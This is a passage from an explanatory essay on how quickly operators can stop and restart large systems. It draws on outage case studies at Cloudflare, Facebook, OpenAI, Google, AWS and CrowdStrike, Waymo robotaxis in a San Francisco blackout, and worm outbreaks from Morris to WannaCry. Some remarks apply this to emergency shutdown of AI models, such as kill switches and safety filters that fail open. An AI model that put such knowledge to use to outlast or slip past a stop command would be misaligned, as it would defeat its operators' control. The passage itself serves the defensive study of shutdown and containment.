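The login trouble accounted for at most five of the 27 minutes, and diagnosis took three times as long. The kill switch still saved time, because the planned rollback would have required engineers to build the entire firewall twice. With the switch, they could first restore the websites without the firewall, leaving Cloudflare's other protections on, and then test the repair in a single city before turning the firewall back on at 14:52.

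### Facebook, 4 October 2021

Facebook's outage lasted about six hours, largely because engineers lost remote access to the machines and then had trouble reaching them in person. It began during routine maintenance, when an engineer ran a command meant to measure spare capacity on the backbone, the private network that links the company's data centres. The command disconnected the whole network. Facebook had a tool that checked such commands for mistakes, but a bug kept it from blocking this one (Facebook, 2021).

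An automatic safeguard then made the outage worse. Facebook's smaller sites ran the servers that translate its web names into numerical addresses. Each server was programmed to stop advertising its location to the rest of the internet if it could not reach a data centre, because that suggested its own connection was faulty. This is sensible when one site has a problem, but when the backbone failed, the servers at every site stopped advertising at once. They were still working, but nobody could find them, and many of the tools that engineers used to investigate outages stopped working too.

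Facebook had an out-of-band network, a separate connection for managing machines when the main one fails, but that was also down. The company sent engineers to the data centres, where security measures caused further delay because they make the buildings hard to enter and the equipment hard to modify, even with physical access. *What Caused the Facebook Outage?*, in Communications of the ACM, summarises news reports from the time that engineers could not get in.

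Facebook concluded that strong everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare accident. Fred Cohen, a security researcher, told Communications of the ACM that the company was negligent to let one command do so much damage without adequate fail-safes. Facebook's argument is a fair defence of the locks on its buildings, but it does not justify a backup network that failed along with the main one. With a working backup, the engineers might not have needed to enter the buildings.

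### OpenAI, 11 December 2024

OpenAI's engineers were installing new monitoring software that made every machine send resource-intensive requests to its cluster's control plane. In the largest clusters, thousands of machines did this at once and overwhelmed the control plane. The engineers were locked out of the clusters for more than an hour after they found the fault.

Alerts went off at 3:13 p.m. Pacific time, and the engineers knew the cause by 3:16, just as the first customers noticed trouble. They had to remove the monitoring software, but they could only do so through the control plane, which was too overloaded to respond. They tried making the clusters smaller, blocking new requests to the control plane, and giving it more computing power, all at the same time. The first cluster recovered at 4:36, 80 minutes after the diagnosis, and the last at 7:38.

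OpenAI had tested the software on a smaller cluster and then installed it across the fleet over about half an hour, but neither step gave much protection because the damage took time to appear. Programs in a cluster find one another through an address list that depends on the control plane, and each machine kept a temporary copy of the list, which hid the damage at first. Services began to fail as the copies expired over about 20 minutes, but by then the software was on nearly every cluster. A gradual rollout only helps if engineers wait long enough at each step for a fault to show.

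For a short time, OpenAI's models kept answering users from clusters that its engineers could not send commands to. The engineers still had some control over where requests went, and at 3:27 they began moving traffic away from the affected clusters.

OpenAI promised emergency "break-glass" access to the control plane "in any circumstances". It also planned to keep the data plane running longer without the control plane. The second change would spare users an outage, but it would also let a harmful program run longer while nobody could send commands to its cluster.

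### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

At Google, the fault spread much faster than the command to stop it. The fault was in Service Control, a program that checks whether each request to Google's cloud services is within the customer's permitted usage. Google had added a feature to the program on 29 May, region by region. The new code could crash the program, but only when it processed a certain kind of usage policy, and none appeared during the rollout. Hochstein (2025), in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, compares code like this to a land mine, because each region looks healthy until something triggers the code.

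That happened two weeks later, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, when someone added a policy with blank fields. Google's databases copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control began crashing in every region. Google's incident report, which appears in full in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a customer's outage log, gives the following times:

| Time from the start | What had happened |
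|---|---|
| Within 2 minutes | Engineers were investigating |
| Within 10 minutes | They had found the cause |
| About 25 minutes | A "red button" to disable the feature was ready to send |
| Within 40 minutes | The red button had reached all regions |
| Up to 2 hours 40 minutes | Service Control had recovered in the slowest region |

Google had included the red button with the new feature, but engineers needed about 15 minutes to prepare it and another 15 to roll it out, while the faulty policy had spread in seconds. Smaller regions recovered first. In us-central1, one of the larger ones, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded their database, and engineers had to slow the restarts.

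The outage also disabled Google's public status page, so the company took about an hour to post its first notice. Some customers also lost their own monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud. Circular dependencies can therefore delay people in noticing a fault as well as in stopping it.

### Cloudflare's outages of late 2025

Cloudflare had another major outage on 18 November 2025. Its system for detecting bots (programs that visit websites automatically) read a settings file that a database regenerated every five minutes. After a change to the database, some versions of the file were more than twice the normal length. The software that handled web traffic accepted at most 200 entries and crashed when a version had more.

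Good and bad versions of the file alternated at first, so the network kept recovering and failing again. According to *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025), this led staff to suspect an attack. Cloudflare's status page, hosted by another company, also went down by coincidence. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31 UTC, three minutes after the first customer errors, but the team was not confident about the cause until 13:37. The team stopped distributing new files at 14:24 and had a good version on the whole network by 14:30.

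The Access login service also failed again. People who were already logged in could carry on, but most others could not log in until engineers bypassed the failed part at 13:05. Prince promised several improvements, including more global kill switches.

On 5 December, 17 days later, one of Cloudflare's existing kill switches caused an outage. Engineers were protecting customers from a newly discovered weakness in React, a popular tool for building websites, by gradually increasing how much of each request the firewall inspected. They found that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time, so the engineers turned it off with the kill switch.

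The testing tool used an "execute" firewall rule, which runs another set of rules. Cloudflare had often used the kill switch on other types of rule, but never on an "execute" rule. The switch correctly skipped the rule, but a later part of the program looked for the skipped rule's results, found nothing and crashed. Cloudflare (2025) reported that the bug had existed for years and that the engineers had followed the written procedure.

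The switch took effect at 08:47 UTC. Within one minute the change had spread across the network, and customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic were getting errors. Automatic alerts went off at 08:50. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, 24 minutes after it began, and the outage ended a minute later. TechInformed reported that Anthropic's chatbot, Claude.ai, was among the services that went down.

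The table compares four of the outages. The last column covers the time it took for the command or correction to spread and work.

| Outage | Minutes to notice | Further minutes until the command went out | Minutes to spread and work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, July 2019 | 3 | 22 | 2 |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | 2 | 23 | 15 |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | 3 | 173 | 6 |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | 3 | 21 | 1 |

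Spreading the command took 24 of the 274 minutes in total, or about 9%. Most of the rest was spent finding the cause, preparing the command and getting access to the controls. Cloudflare has not published a breakdown of the 21 minutes in December, but its *Code Orange* (2025) acknowledges that security systems kept staff from the tools they needed in both the November and December outages.

### Instant or staged commands

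Cloudflare sent firewall rules through its instant channel because attackers act quickly. In May 2019 it had used the channel to protect customers from a serious flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software. It released ordinary software in stages over hours or days, first to a site that only its employees used, then to some non-paying customers, then to three test sites with all kinds of customers, and finally to everyone. An instant channel can stop a fault everywhere within seconds, but it can spread one just as fast, as the security company CrowdStrike also found with a faulty update in 2024.

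An invented example shows the size of the trade-off. Suppose a company sends a stop command to 1% of its machines at once, to 10% after 30 minutes, to 50% after an hour and to all of them after an hour and a half. While it waits, the program keeps running on 99%, then 90%, then 50% of the machines:

*(0.99 + 0.90 + 0.50) × 30 minutes ≈ 72 minutes*

Stopping in stages rather than all at once allows as much extra harm as the program would do in 72 minutes of running on every machine. But if the stop command itself is faulty and engineers catch the mistake in the first half hour, only 1% of the service fails, which is equivalent to about 18 seconds of a full outage.

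Routine changes should therefore go out in stages, since a delay does little harm, while emergency stops should go out at once. Cloudflare adopted roughly this policy for firewall rules after 2019, with staged releases by default and an instant option for active attacks. But in the December outage, the engineers used a control built for emergencies to make a routine change, turning off a tool that nobody needed. They could have tried the change on a few machines first.

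Hochstein, who had written about Google's land mine, supports kill switches because they give engineers more ways to respond to surprises. But Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) explains that every safety feature also makes a system more complicated and can fail in new ways. Hochstein has long suspected that most major outages in very reliable systems involve either a fix for a smaller problem or a feature meant to improve reliability. Facebook's safeguard, OpenAI's monitoring software and Cloudflare's kill switch all fit this pattern. Companies can reduce the risk by testing a kill switch in stages, on every type of component it might have to stop, so that they can trust it to act everywhere at once in an emergency.

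### Cloudflare's "Fail Small" plan

On 19 December 2025 Cloudflare announced a plan called "Code Orange: Fail Small", which took priority over all its other work. The company would release settings in stages, make its programs handle bad data better, remove circular dependencies, and improve emergency ("break-glass") access.

Work on the plan caused another outage on 20 February 2026. Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses to Cloudflare. Staff had removed these blocks by hand at customers' request, and Cloudflare wrote a program to do this automatically. Because of a bug, the program requested the list of all such blocks instead of only those awaiting removal, and began deleting them one after another. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) points out that an attempt to improve reliability had once again contributed to an outage.

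The program began withdrawing blocks at 17:56 UTC, staff learned of a problem at 18:13, and an engineer stopped the program at 18:46 (Tuber and Trumic, *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, 2026). In those 50 minutes it withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks. At that rate it would have needed more than three hours to withdraw them all. The stop took twice as long as in December, but three-quarters of the blocks were still in service because the program worked gradually. Restoring the last of the withdrawn blocks took until 23:03.

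Cloudflare plans to add a circuit breaker that halts such changes when they happen too fast or affect too many customers. That would help with a program like this one, because the machines that carried out its commands did not detect that it was faulty.

Cloudflare announced later in 2026 that it had finished the plan. Most internal settings changes now go through Snapstone, a new system that releases them gradually, watches for errors and automatically reverses a change that causes them. If a machine receives a file it cannot read, it keeps using the previous version. Cloudflare also set up backup logins for 18 important services. Previously only a handful of people had emergency ("break-glass") access, and it covered few tools. On 7 April 2026 more than 200 staff practised using the backup logins.

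### Keeping the controls working

The failures suggest that a company should be able to send a stop command without relying on the system it wants to stop. This requires a separate network, a separate login service and some way to contact colleagues. Facebook's case shows that a second route is not enough if the same fault can disable both. Engineers can test whether the second route works independently by switching off the main system and trying to send a command.

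Dependencies are easy to miss, even in recent designs. Google divides its cloud regions into zones so that a failure in one should not affect the others. When a London zone lost power on 20 October 2026, customers in neighbouring zones also had problems, partly because their control systems depended on components in the failed zone, according to Google Cloud (2026). The building's emergency generators did not start because a sensor detected voltage on a cable that workers had disconnected for repairs. When staff tried to switch to another power supply remotely, the controller blocked the command because of the same reading. The batteries had run out by the time staff made the switch another way.

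Break-glass access helps when the normal login fails, but it also gives intruders another way in. Facebook's preference for strict security is reasonable for commands that can change anything. An emergency login that can only stop a system would be less risky, because an intruder who stole it could cause an outage but could not read private data or install software. Cloudflare's 2019 kill switch could similarly turn off a component but not rewrite it, though staff still needed full access to the control panel to use it.

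Staff also need to practise with the actual emergency tools. For years, Facebook had run "storm" drills in which engineers took a data centre or an entire region offline. Facebook credits these drills with helping staff restore services in October 2021 without causing new crashes. But the drills had never covered the loss of the backbone, which was the part that went badly. After the London power failure, Google told staff there to practise the new emergency procedure twice a shift, including starting the generators by hand.

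Deciding what machines should do when they lose contact with the control system is more difficult. Google and Cloudflare now want many of their programs to "fail open", meaning that the programs keep serving customers when a check stops working. This is sensible for a check on usage limits, but an AI model that failed open would answer without its safety check. In February 2026 a faulty setting disrupted the safety filter that all of Google's Gemini models share, and customers received errors for up to 1 hour and 58 minutes. The errors suggest that the models did not just keep answering without the filter.

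There is little direct evidence that these measures shorten a stop. Cloudflare identified both the login problem and the lack of practice in 2019, yet both slowed it down again in 2025. A partial outage on 26 November 2026 is a small sign of progress. According to outages.live's *Cloudflare* (2026), customers had trouble with the dashboard and some controls, but the network kept delivering stored web pages and its security features kept working. The control system's failure did not bring down the network, but for an emergency stop it matters more whether the controls keep working when the network fails.

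Even a year without another global outage would not prove much. If such outages happen at random about once every two years, any given year has a 61% chance of passing without one. Drills could give better evidence, because a company can measure how long a test command takes to reach the last machine. Cloudflare's account of its April drill includes no times.

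## Why recovery takes longer than the stop

Withdrawing a fault keeps it from spreading further but does not repair the machines it has already damaged or restart the services that depended on them. After failures at the security company CrowdStrike and at Amazon's cloud division, these repairs and restarts took far longer than finding and withdrawing the fault.

### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that companies install on their computers to detect attacks. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent out a new settings file for the Windows version. The file required Falcon to check 21 pieces of data, but the program supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing one, it read the wrong part of the computer's memory and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage*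 (2024) estimated that the file affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

CrowdStrike released new versions of Falcon in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. It skipped those stages for settings files to get them out faster, as Cloudflare had done with its firewall rules. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the company now releases settings files in stages too.

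Machines that came online after 05:27 were safe. The withdrawal did much less for those that had already crashed, because Falcon loads early in startup to catch malware that starts before other programs. An affected machine restarted, loaded Falcon, read the bad file from its own disk and crashed again. To get the corrected file, it had to connect to the internet and finish the download before the next crash. CrowdStrike's *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) advised customers to plug in a network cable before restarting, because a wired connection starts working sooner than Wi-Fi.

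If that failed, someone had to repair the machine by hand. They started Windows in safe mode, a reduced version for repairs, then found the CrowdStrike folder, deleted the file and restarted the machine. If the disk was encrypted, they might also need its recovery key. Servers in a cloud data centre needed a different method. Engineers could detach the crashed server's virtual disk, attach it to a healthy server, delete the file there and move the disk back.

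CrowdStrike introduced automated repair methods on 22 July, three days after the crash. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of the Windows machines running Falcon were online on 24 July, and about 99% on 29 July. The number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so 99% was close to normal. Reaching that level took almost 11 days, about 200 times as long as the bad file was available. The percentages make the recovery look faster than it was, because they include machines that never crashed.

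Some organisations recovered much sooner. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* (Dennis, Evans and colleagues, 2025) describes the response at ECU Health, a group of nine hospitals in North Carolina. The group recorded 8,647 crashes, affecting about 60% of its devices. Most of the machines worked again after a restart, but 729 needed hands-on repair. The group had most of its devices back within 24 hours. Many of its servers load a clean, approved copy of their software every time they start and discard any changes made since, so restarting them removed the bad file.

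Delta Air Lines returned to normal on 25 July, four days after most other airlines, according to *Southwest’s crisis 2 years ago should have been a warning to Delta* (Webster, 2024). About half of Delta's systems ran on Windows, and staff had to repair and restart each affected one by hand. According to Delta, the systems then had to exchange data until their records agreed again. The slowest was the program that makes sure every flight has a full crew in the right place. CIO Dive reports that the program could not process all the changes the shutdown had caused. Delta cancelled 32% of its flights on the Friday of the crash and 36% on the Sunday.

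### Amazon Web Services, 19–20 October 2025

The outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) began with an empty address record. Programs in its northern Virginia region use the record to find DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services need. AWS updates such records automatically, running several independent copies of the updating program in case one fails. One copy was running late and replaced a new set of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old set because it was out of date, which left the record empty. The automation could not repair the error, so engineers had to fix it by hand.

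AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* gives the following times:

| Pacific time | Time from the start | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m., 19 October | – | Programs could no longer find the database |
| 12:38 a.m., 20 October | 50 minutes | Engineers had found the cause |
| 2:25 a.m. | 2 hours 37 minutes | Engineers had restored the address records |
| 5:28 a.m. | 5 hours 40 minutes | Customers could start some new virtual servers |
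| 10:36 a.m. | 10 hours 48 minutes | New servers were getting network settings at normal speed |
| 2:20 p.m. | 14 hours 32 minutes | The main outage had ended |
| 4:05 a.m., 21 October | 28 hours 17 minutes | The last Redshift data-analysis clusters were available |

Much of the delay came from EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. EC2's management program keeps a temporary record, called a lease, for each physical server and must renew it every few minutes using the DynamoDB database. While DynamoDB was unreachable, the leases gradually expired. Virtual servers already running kept running, but no new ones could start on a machine without a lease.

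When the database came back, the management program tried to renew all the expired leases at once. There were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS had no recovery procedure for this, so its engineers cautiously tried several remedies. At 4:14 a.m., almost two hours after the database had recovered, they limited the incoming work and restarted some of the management machines, which emptied their queues. All the leases were back 74 minutes later. Google had a similar problem in June, when programs overloaded their database as they restarted.

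New virtual servers then had to wait for network settings, because those updates had piled up too. Some of the new servers belonged to AWS's load balancers, which distribute traffic. An automatic health check took servers without settings out of service, then put them back when the next check succeeded. The repeated switching overloaded the health check, and AWS began to lose working capacity as well. Engineers stopped these errors at 9:36 a.m. by turning off part of the automatic removal.

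AWS also switched off the automation for DynamoDB's address records worldwide until it could fix the bug. AWS considers this automation crucial for adding capacity and coping with broken hardware, but existing address records keep working without it, so AWS could stop it without cutting customers off from the database.

People who relied on AWS had to wait for all of this. Users lost access to services including ChatGPT and the payment app Venmo, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025). An Amazon worker told GeekWire about spending 10 hours on standby in case the system came back.

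### How long a backlog takes to clear

When a service stops but requests for it keep arriving, it restarts with a backlog. It can reduce the backlog only with the capacity left over after handling new requests:

*time to clear = backlog ÷ (capacity − arrivals)*

Suppose a service receives 100 requests an hour and can handle 120, which is 20% more than it normally needs. A one-hour halt leaves 100 requests waiting:

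*100 ÷ (120 − 100) = 5 hours*

With only 5% spare capacity, the backlog from the same halt would take 20 hours to clear. *Avoiding insurmountable queue backlogs*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, points out that the service would need twice its normal capacity to catch up within an hour. The formula assumes that every request is queued. A service that rejects requests while it is down recovers faster because it has no queue to work through, but its users have to resend their requests.

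If users or their programs ask again too soon, the backlog may never clear. Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, simulated a server that could handle 10 requests a second and normally received 9.5. A program that got no answer within nine seconds sent its request again, up to three times. The team raised arrivals to 20 a second for 200 seconds and then returned them to normal. By the formula, a queue of 100 should have cleared in 200 seconds:

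*100 ÷ (10 − 9.5) = 200 seconds*

In one example of an overloaded server, a request at the back of the full queue waited about 10 seconds, so the program that sent it gave up and sent another. Each original request could become four, and arrivals could reach 38 a second, almost four times what the server could handle. The queue was still full 600 seconds after the surge in requests had ended, but it emptied quickly when new arrivals were limited to eight a second. Alvaro and colleagues proved that in their model a full queue eventually empties by chance even without a limit, but the expected time until it does rises steeply with the queue's length.

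Operators therefore have to limit how many requests they accept after a restart, even though this means turning users away from a service that is working again. AWS began to relax its limits on EC2 at 11:23 a.m., nine hours after repairing the address records, and lifted the last limits by 1:50 p.m.

*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that turning users away is often a poor remedy for overload, because the problem is how the system schedules repeated requests. In the paper's model, the overload disappears if programs wait longer after each failed attempt, or if the server answers original requests before repeats. But engineers have to build in these rules beforehand. The paper notes that, according to outage reports, only drastic measures such as a restart have freed real systems once they were stuck.

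Operators must also decide which of the waiting requests to keep. Amazon's customers usually want their newest data first, so some of its systems move old requests to a separate queue or delete them. After an emergency stop, doing this can also improve safety, because restarting the service could carry out payments, trades or other waiting tasks that a faulty program created.

### Why dependence delays a stop

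A one-hour halt disrupts a service with 20% spare capacity for six hours, because the backlog takes another five hours to clear. The more people depend on the service, the more disruption a needless halt causes, and the stronger the evidence of harm has to be before a stop seems worthwhile.

*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports that scans of US hospitals' internet addresses found disruption at 759 of 2,232 hospitals on the day of the outage. Of the 1,098 services that went offline, 239 dealt directly with patient care, including fetal monitoring and access to scans. Most of the services recovered within six hours, but about 8% took more than two days. The internet scans could detect that a system had stopped responding, but not whether patients were harmed. CBS News reported that some hospitals cancelled non-urgent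 operations and then had a backlog of appointments to reschedule.

Airlines and payment companies face similar pressures, because an outage strands passengers and stops people from paying. People and government agencies also depend on AI models. But the outages at the hospitals and Delta are only indirect evidence that dependence delays a stop, since nobody there chose to turn the computers off. The closest documented example is AWS's lease program, where engineers had no procedure to follow and spent almost two hours carefully trying to fix the program before they restarted it.

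A fallback makes the decision to halt easier because users lose less during the halt. In the months before the crash, ECU Health had given clinical staff mobile phones. Many kept working, so nurses could continue giving medication when nearby computers were down. The hospitals were also lucky that the crash came in the middle of the night, when few people were using the system, and that some patient-record servers were idle and didn't receive the bad file.

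### Robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service there, had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes a car stopped and sent a remote employee a request to confirm that it was safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came in faster than staff could answer them.

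During San Francisco's December power outage, Waymo robotaxis waiting for an answer stood still in the road, some in the middle of intersections. Stopping there did not leave them in a safe state, because other traffic had to get past them. SFCTA, the county transport authority, reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this is probably a count of stops rather than cars, as Fortune (2025) put the local fleet in the hundreds. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) cites Waymo's own data for nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes.

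People had to retrieve cars in person in at least 63 cases. According to SFCTA, stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo told the state regulator its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". City dispatchers called the company's emergency hotline 31 times and were on hold for 53 minutes during one call, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis also blocked one another, so staff might have had to move them in a particular order.

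Waymo eventually paused the service, told the cars to pull over and park, and then brought them back to its depots in waves. A parked car is in a safe state, but parking requires a working car, a free space and often a connection to the company. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the blackout also disrupted mobile networks and warns that hundreds of robotaxis could freeze during an earthquake, flood or fire.

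Waymo has since begun to give its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections with fewer requests for help. In the backlog formula, this reduces arrivals, meaning new requests, instead of adding staff. The drawback is less human supervision at the moments when the cars' designers originally wanted a person to check.

### Whether a deliberate shutdown would be different

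None of the three companies intended to shut anything down, so a reader could reasonably object that their experience shows how hard it is to keep a system running rather than to stop one.

CrowdStrike's case, however, was partly a failure to stop. Withdrawing the faulty file stopped the crashes only on computers that still worked well enough to receive a replacement. On the others, the file stayed on the disk and caused a new crash at each restart. CrowdStrike stopped distributing the file after 78 minutes, but the crashes took several days to stop.

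The objection is right that an orderly shutdown would avoid these repairs. The computers could start again, so nobody would have to visit thousands of machines to delete a file. The 11-day recovery from the CrowdStrike outage is therefore a poor estimate of how long a service takes to restart after someone uses a kill switch.

AWS's delays apply much more directly to a deliberate shutdown. The leases expired because the database was unreachable, and they would also have expired if AWS had deliberately switched it off for two and a half hours. With advance notice, engineers could have limited incoming work before turning the database back on. In an emergency they would probably have had no notice, but they could have prepared and practised a restart procedure beforehand. AWS is now building tests of how its lease program recovers.

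Users need a fallback whether a service stops by accident or by design, since a doctor without test results faces the same problem in both cases. An operator can find out in advance who depends on a system and what they would use instead. An operator who never intends to run the system again has no restart to plan or backlog to clear, but the system's users need a permanent replacement.

An operator can reduce all of these problems by stopping only the harmful part of a system. AWS turned off the automatic removal of servers and the automation for its address records while the rest of its cloud kept running. Neither stop left customers with a backlog, and AWS could make both before it had a permanent fix. This only works if engineers have built the system so that they can switch off the harmful part separately.

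## Stopping programs that spread by themselves

The operators of a cloud service or a robotaxi fleet have access to their machines and the right to stop them. A worm spreads by copying itself to other machines, and nobody has access to all the machines it infects or the right to stop them. There is no list of infected machines, and the number of copies keeps growing while defenders work out what the program does.

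### How a worm grows

Many worms pick internet addresses at random and try to break into whatever computer they find there. Their spread follows an equation that epidemiologists use for infectious diseases:

*di/dt = βi(1 − i)*

Here *i* is the infected share of all vulnerable machines, and *di/dt* is how fast that share grows. The contact rate *β* is the number of vulnerable machines that one copy finds per unit of time. The equation includes the factor *1 − i*, the share still uninfected, because finding a machine that already has the worm infects no new machine.

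At the start almost every vulnerable machine is uninfected, so the number of copies doubles at regular intervals:

*doubling time = ln 2 ÷ β ≈ 0.69 ÷ β*

A worm spreads fastest when it has infected half the machines, and then it slows as targets run out. Until that halfway point, each minute of delay allows more new infections than the last. A worm that starts on one machine and doubles every ten minutes will be on 64 machines after an hour, 4,096 after two and about 262,000 after three, if there are enough targets. By contrast, a faulty refund program that loses $1,000 a minute loses the same amount in its third hour as in its first.

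The equation describes the Code Red worm of 19 July 2001 fairly well. Code Red attacked Microsoft's web server software and infected almost 360,000 machines in 14 hours. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) puts its doubling time at about 37 minutes. At that rate, a worm starting from one machine would reach 90% of its targets in a little over 13 hours. Code Red stopped spreading at midnight UTC because it was programmed to attack the White House website from the 20th of the month instead. It began spreading again on 1 August.

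### Slammer, 25 January 2003

Slammer, also called Sapphire, began spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on a Saturday. It used a flaw in Microsoft's database software for which a patch already existed. Code Red had to wait for a reply from each address it tried, but Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte message and could send one message after another without waiting. Early on, an average copy tried about 4,000 addresses a second, and the number of copies doubled about every 8.5 seconds.

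That doubling time gives a *β* of about 0.0815 per second. In the model, the ratio of infected to uninfected machines grows exponentially at that rate. With 75,000 vulnerable machines and one initial infection, the ratio starts at 1 to 74,999 and has to reach 9 to 1 for the worm to infect 90% of them:

*t = ln(9 × 74,999) ÷ 0.0815 ≈ 165 seconds*

| Time from the start | Infected machines in the model |
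|---|---|
| 1 minute | about 130 |
| 2 minutes | about 14,000 |
| 3 minutes | about 73,000 |

A filter that worked everywhere after one minute would have saved almost all the machines, but two minutes later it would have saved almost none.

The real worm spread more slowly than the ideal curve, but it still reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. It followed the curve for only about the first 40 seconds, according to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*. After that, its copies competed for network capacity. At the early scanning rate, 75,000 copies would have scanned 300 million addresses a second, but the measured peak was about 55 million. Some networks failed completely under the load.

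The research team recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour. The true number was probably higher, because a mistake in the worm's random-number generator kept some copies from ever contacting the networks the team was monitoring.

Within an hour, many network operators were blocking the port, or numbered channel, that Slammer used. This relieved the congestion that had disrupted cash machines and flights, but came too late to protect the vulnerable computers. The operators were also lucky that few other programs used that port. If Slammer had spread through the port for web traffic, blocking that port could have done more damage than the worm.

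### How fast and how widely filters must act

Shortly before Slammer appeared, a team at the University of California, San Diego, worked out how quickly defenders would need to respond to such a worm. In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated a worm like Code Red spreading among 360,000 vulnerable machines, each of which tried ten addresses a second once infected. They ran each simulation at least 100 times and planned for an outbreak faster than 95% of those simulated, because a few early lucky hits can greatly speed up the spread. They counted a defence as successful if no more than 1% of the vulnerable machines were infected after 24 hours.

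The team compared two defences. A blacklist blocks all traffic from machines known to have the worm. A content filter blocks any message that contains the worm's code, whichever machine sends it. If every computer on the internet took part, containing the worm required blacklisting each machine within 20 minutes of its infection, or starting the filter within two hours of the first infection.

The 20-minute limit comes from the time an average copy needs to find its first victim. There are 2³² possible addresses, or about 4.3 billion, so that time is:

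*2³² ÷ (10 × 360,000) ≈ 1,193 seconds ≈ 20 minutes*

A worm outbreak dies out if defenders block copies quickly enough that each infects fewer than one other machine on average. A filter that recognizes the worm's code gives them more time, because one description of the code covers every copy, including those nobody has found yet. This advantage disappears if the worm rewrites its code each time it copies itself.

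The real Code Red would have allowed somewhat more time than both limits, since it doubled about every 37 minutes and the simulated worm doubled about every 14. Faster worms would allow far less. When the simulated worm tried 100 addresses a second, the blacklist had to act within 3 minutes and the filter within 18 to keep infections below 10%. At 1,000 addresses a second, even the filter had to act within about two minutes. Slammer grew at almost the same rate as that last simulated worm, because it had fewer targets but tried more addresses a second.

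Expecting every computer to take part is unrealistic, so the team also placed filters on a map of the internet's 11,582 component networks. When the response to the Code Red-like worm took two hours, filters at the borders of three-quarters of customer networks still let it infect more than a quarter of the machines. Filters at the 40 best-connected internet providers kept infections below 5%, because most traffic between other networks passes through those providers.

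Filters at even the 100 best-connected providers missed 0.3% of the routes between networks. Through those gaps, a worm trying 100 addresses a second could infect at least 18% of the machines, however quickly the filters acted.

People are much too slow to meet these limits. During the Code Red outbreak, it took 16 days for most machines to be patched, and thousands were still unpatched after six weeks. *Internet Quarantine* concludes that detection and filtering must be automatic and start within minutes. But a mistaken filter would then block legitimate traffic across the internet just as fast, much as a faulty firewall rule did on Cloudflare's network in 2019.

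### The Morris worm, 2 November 1988

People had more time to stop the Morris worm, the first well-known internet worm, but some of them shut down the channel that carried the instructions for stopping it. The worm infected several thousand of the roughly 60,000 machines then on the internet. It entered through flaws in a mail program and in finger, a service that gave information about users, and through accounts with weak passwords.

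The worm's author had included a check to keep it from infecting the same machine repeatedly, but the check often failed. Copies accumulated and slowed machines so much that administrators noticed the worm. At one MIT centre, staff kept removing it from their machines, but neighbouring machines reinfected them.

When administrators learned that the Morris worm travelled by mail, many turned off their mail service. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) calls this a serious mistake. The worm could still get in by other routes, and the administrators could no longer receive advice by mail. Disconnecting a site from the network completely did protect it, but its users lost every other network service too.

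Andy Sudduth of Harvard posted an anonymous warning to a mailing list for network specialists at 3:34 a.m. on 3 November, about ten and a half hours after the worm's release. He described three steps to block it, including a repair for the finger flaw, which other investigators had not yet found. The message reached a mail relay called relay.cs.net at 3:47 and got stuck there because the relay was offline for most of the crisis.

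Eichin and Rochlis give the delay as 20 hours, but the time stamps they reproduce show that the message took almost 47 hours to get from the relay to the list's server. *A Tour of the Worm* also puts the delay at almost two days. By the time the message arrived, specialists at Berkeley and MIT had worked out the same repairs themselves.

Keith Bostic of Berkeley published the first repair at 5:58 a.m., about 13 hours after the release. He also suggested renaming the program that turns source code into working software, because the worm needed it to install itself. This blocked the worm even on machines with flaws that nobody had found yet. Some administrators got the advice by telephone or through Usenet, a separate system of discussion groups. But some sites had turned off Usenet too. The mail shutdown had created a circular dependency, since administrators needed the network to learn how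 to make it safe.

### WannaCry, 12 May 2017

WannaCry was ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment to unlock them. It spread through a flaw in Windows file sharing and hit computers in nearly 100 countries, including many in Britain's National Health Service. A researcher stopped the original version on its first day by registering a web address, without knowing that this would stop it.

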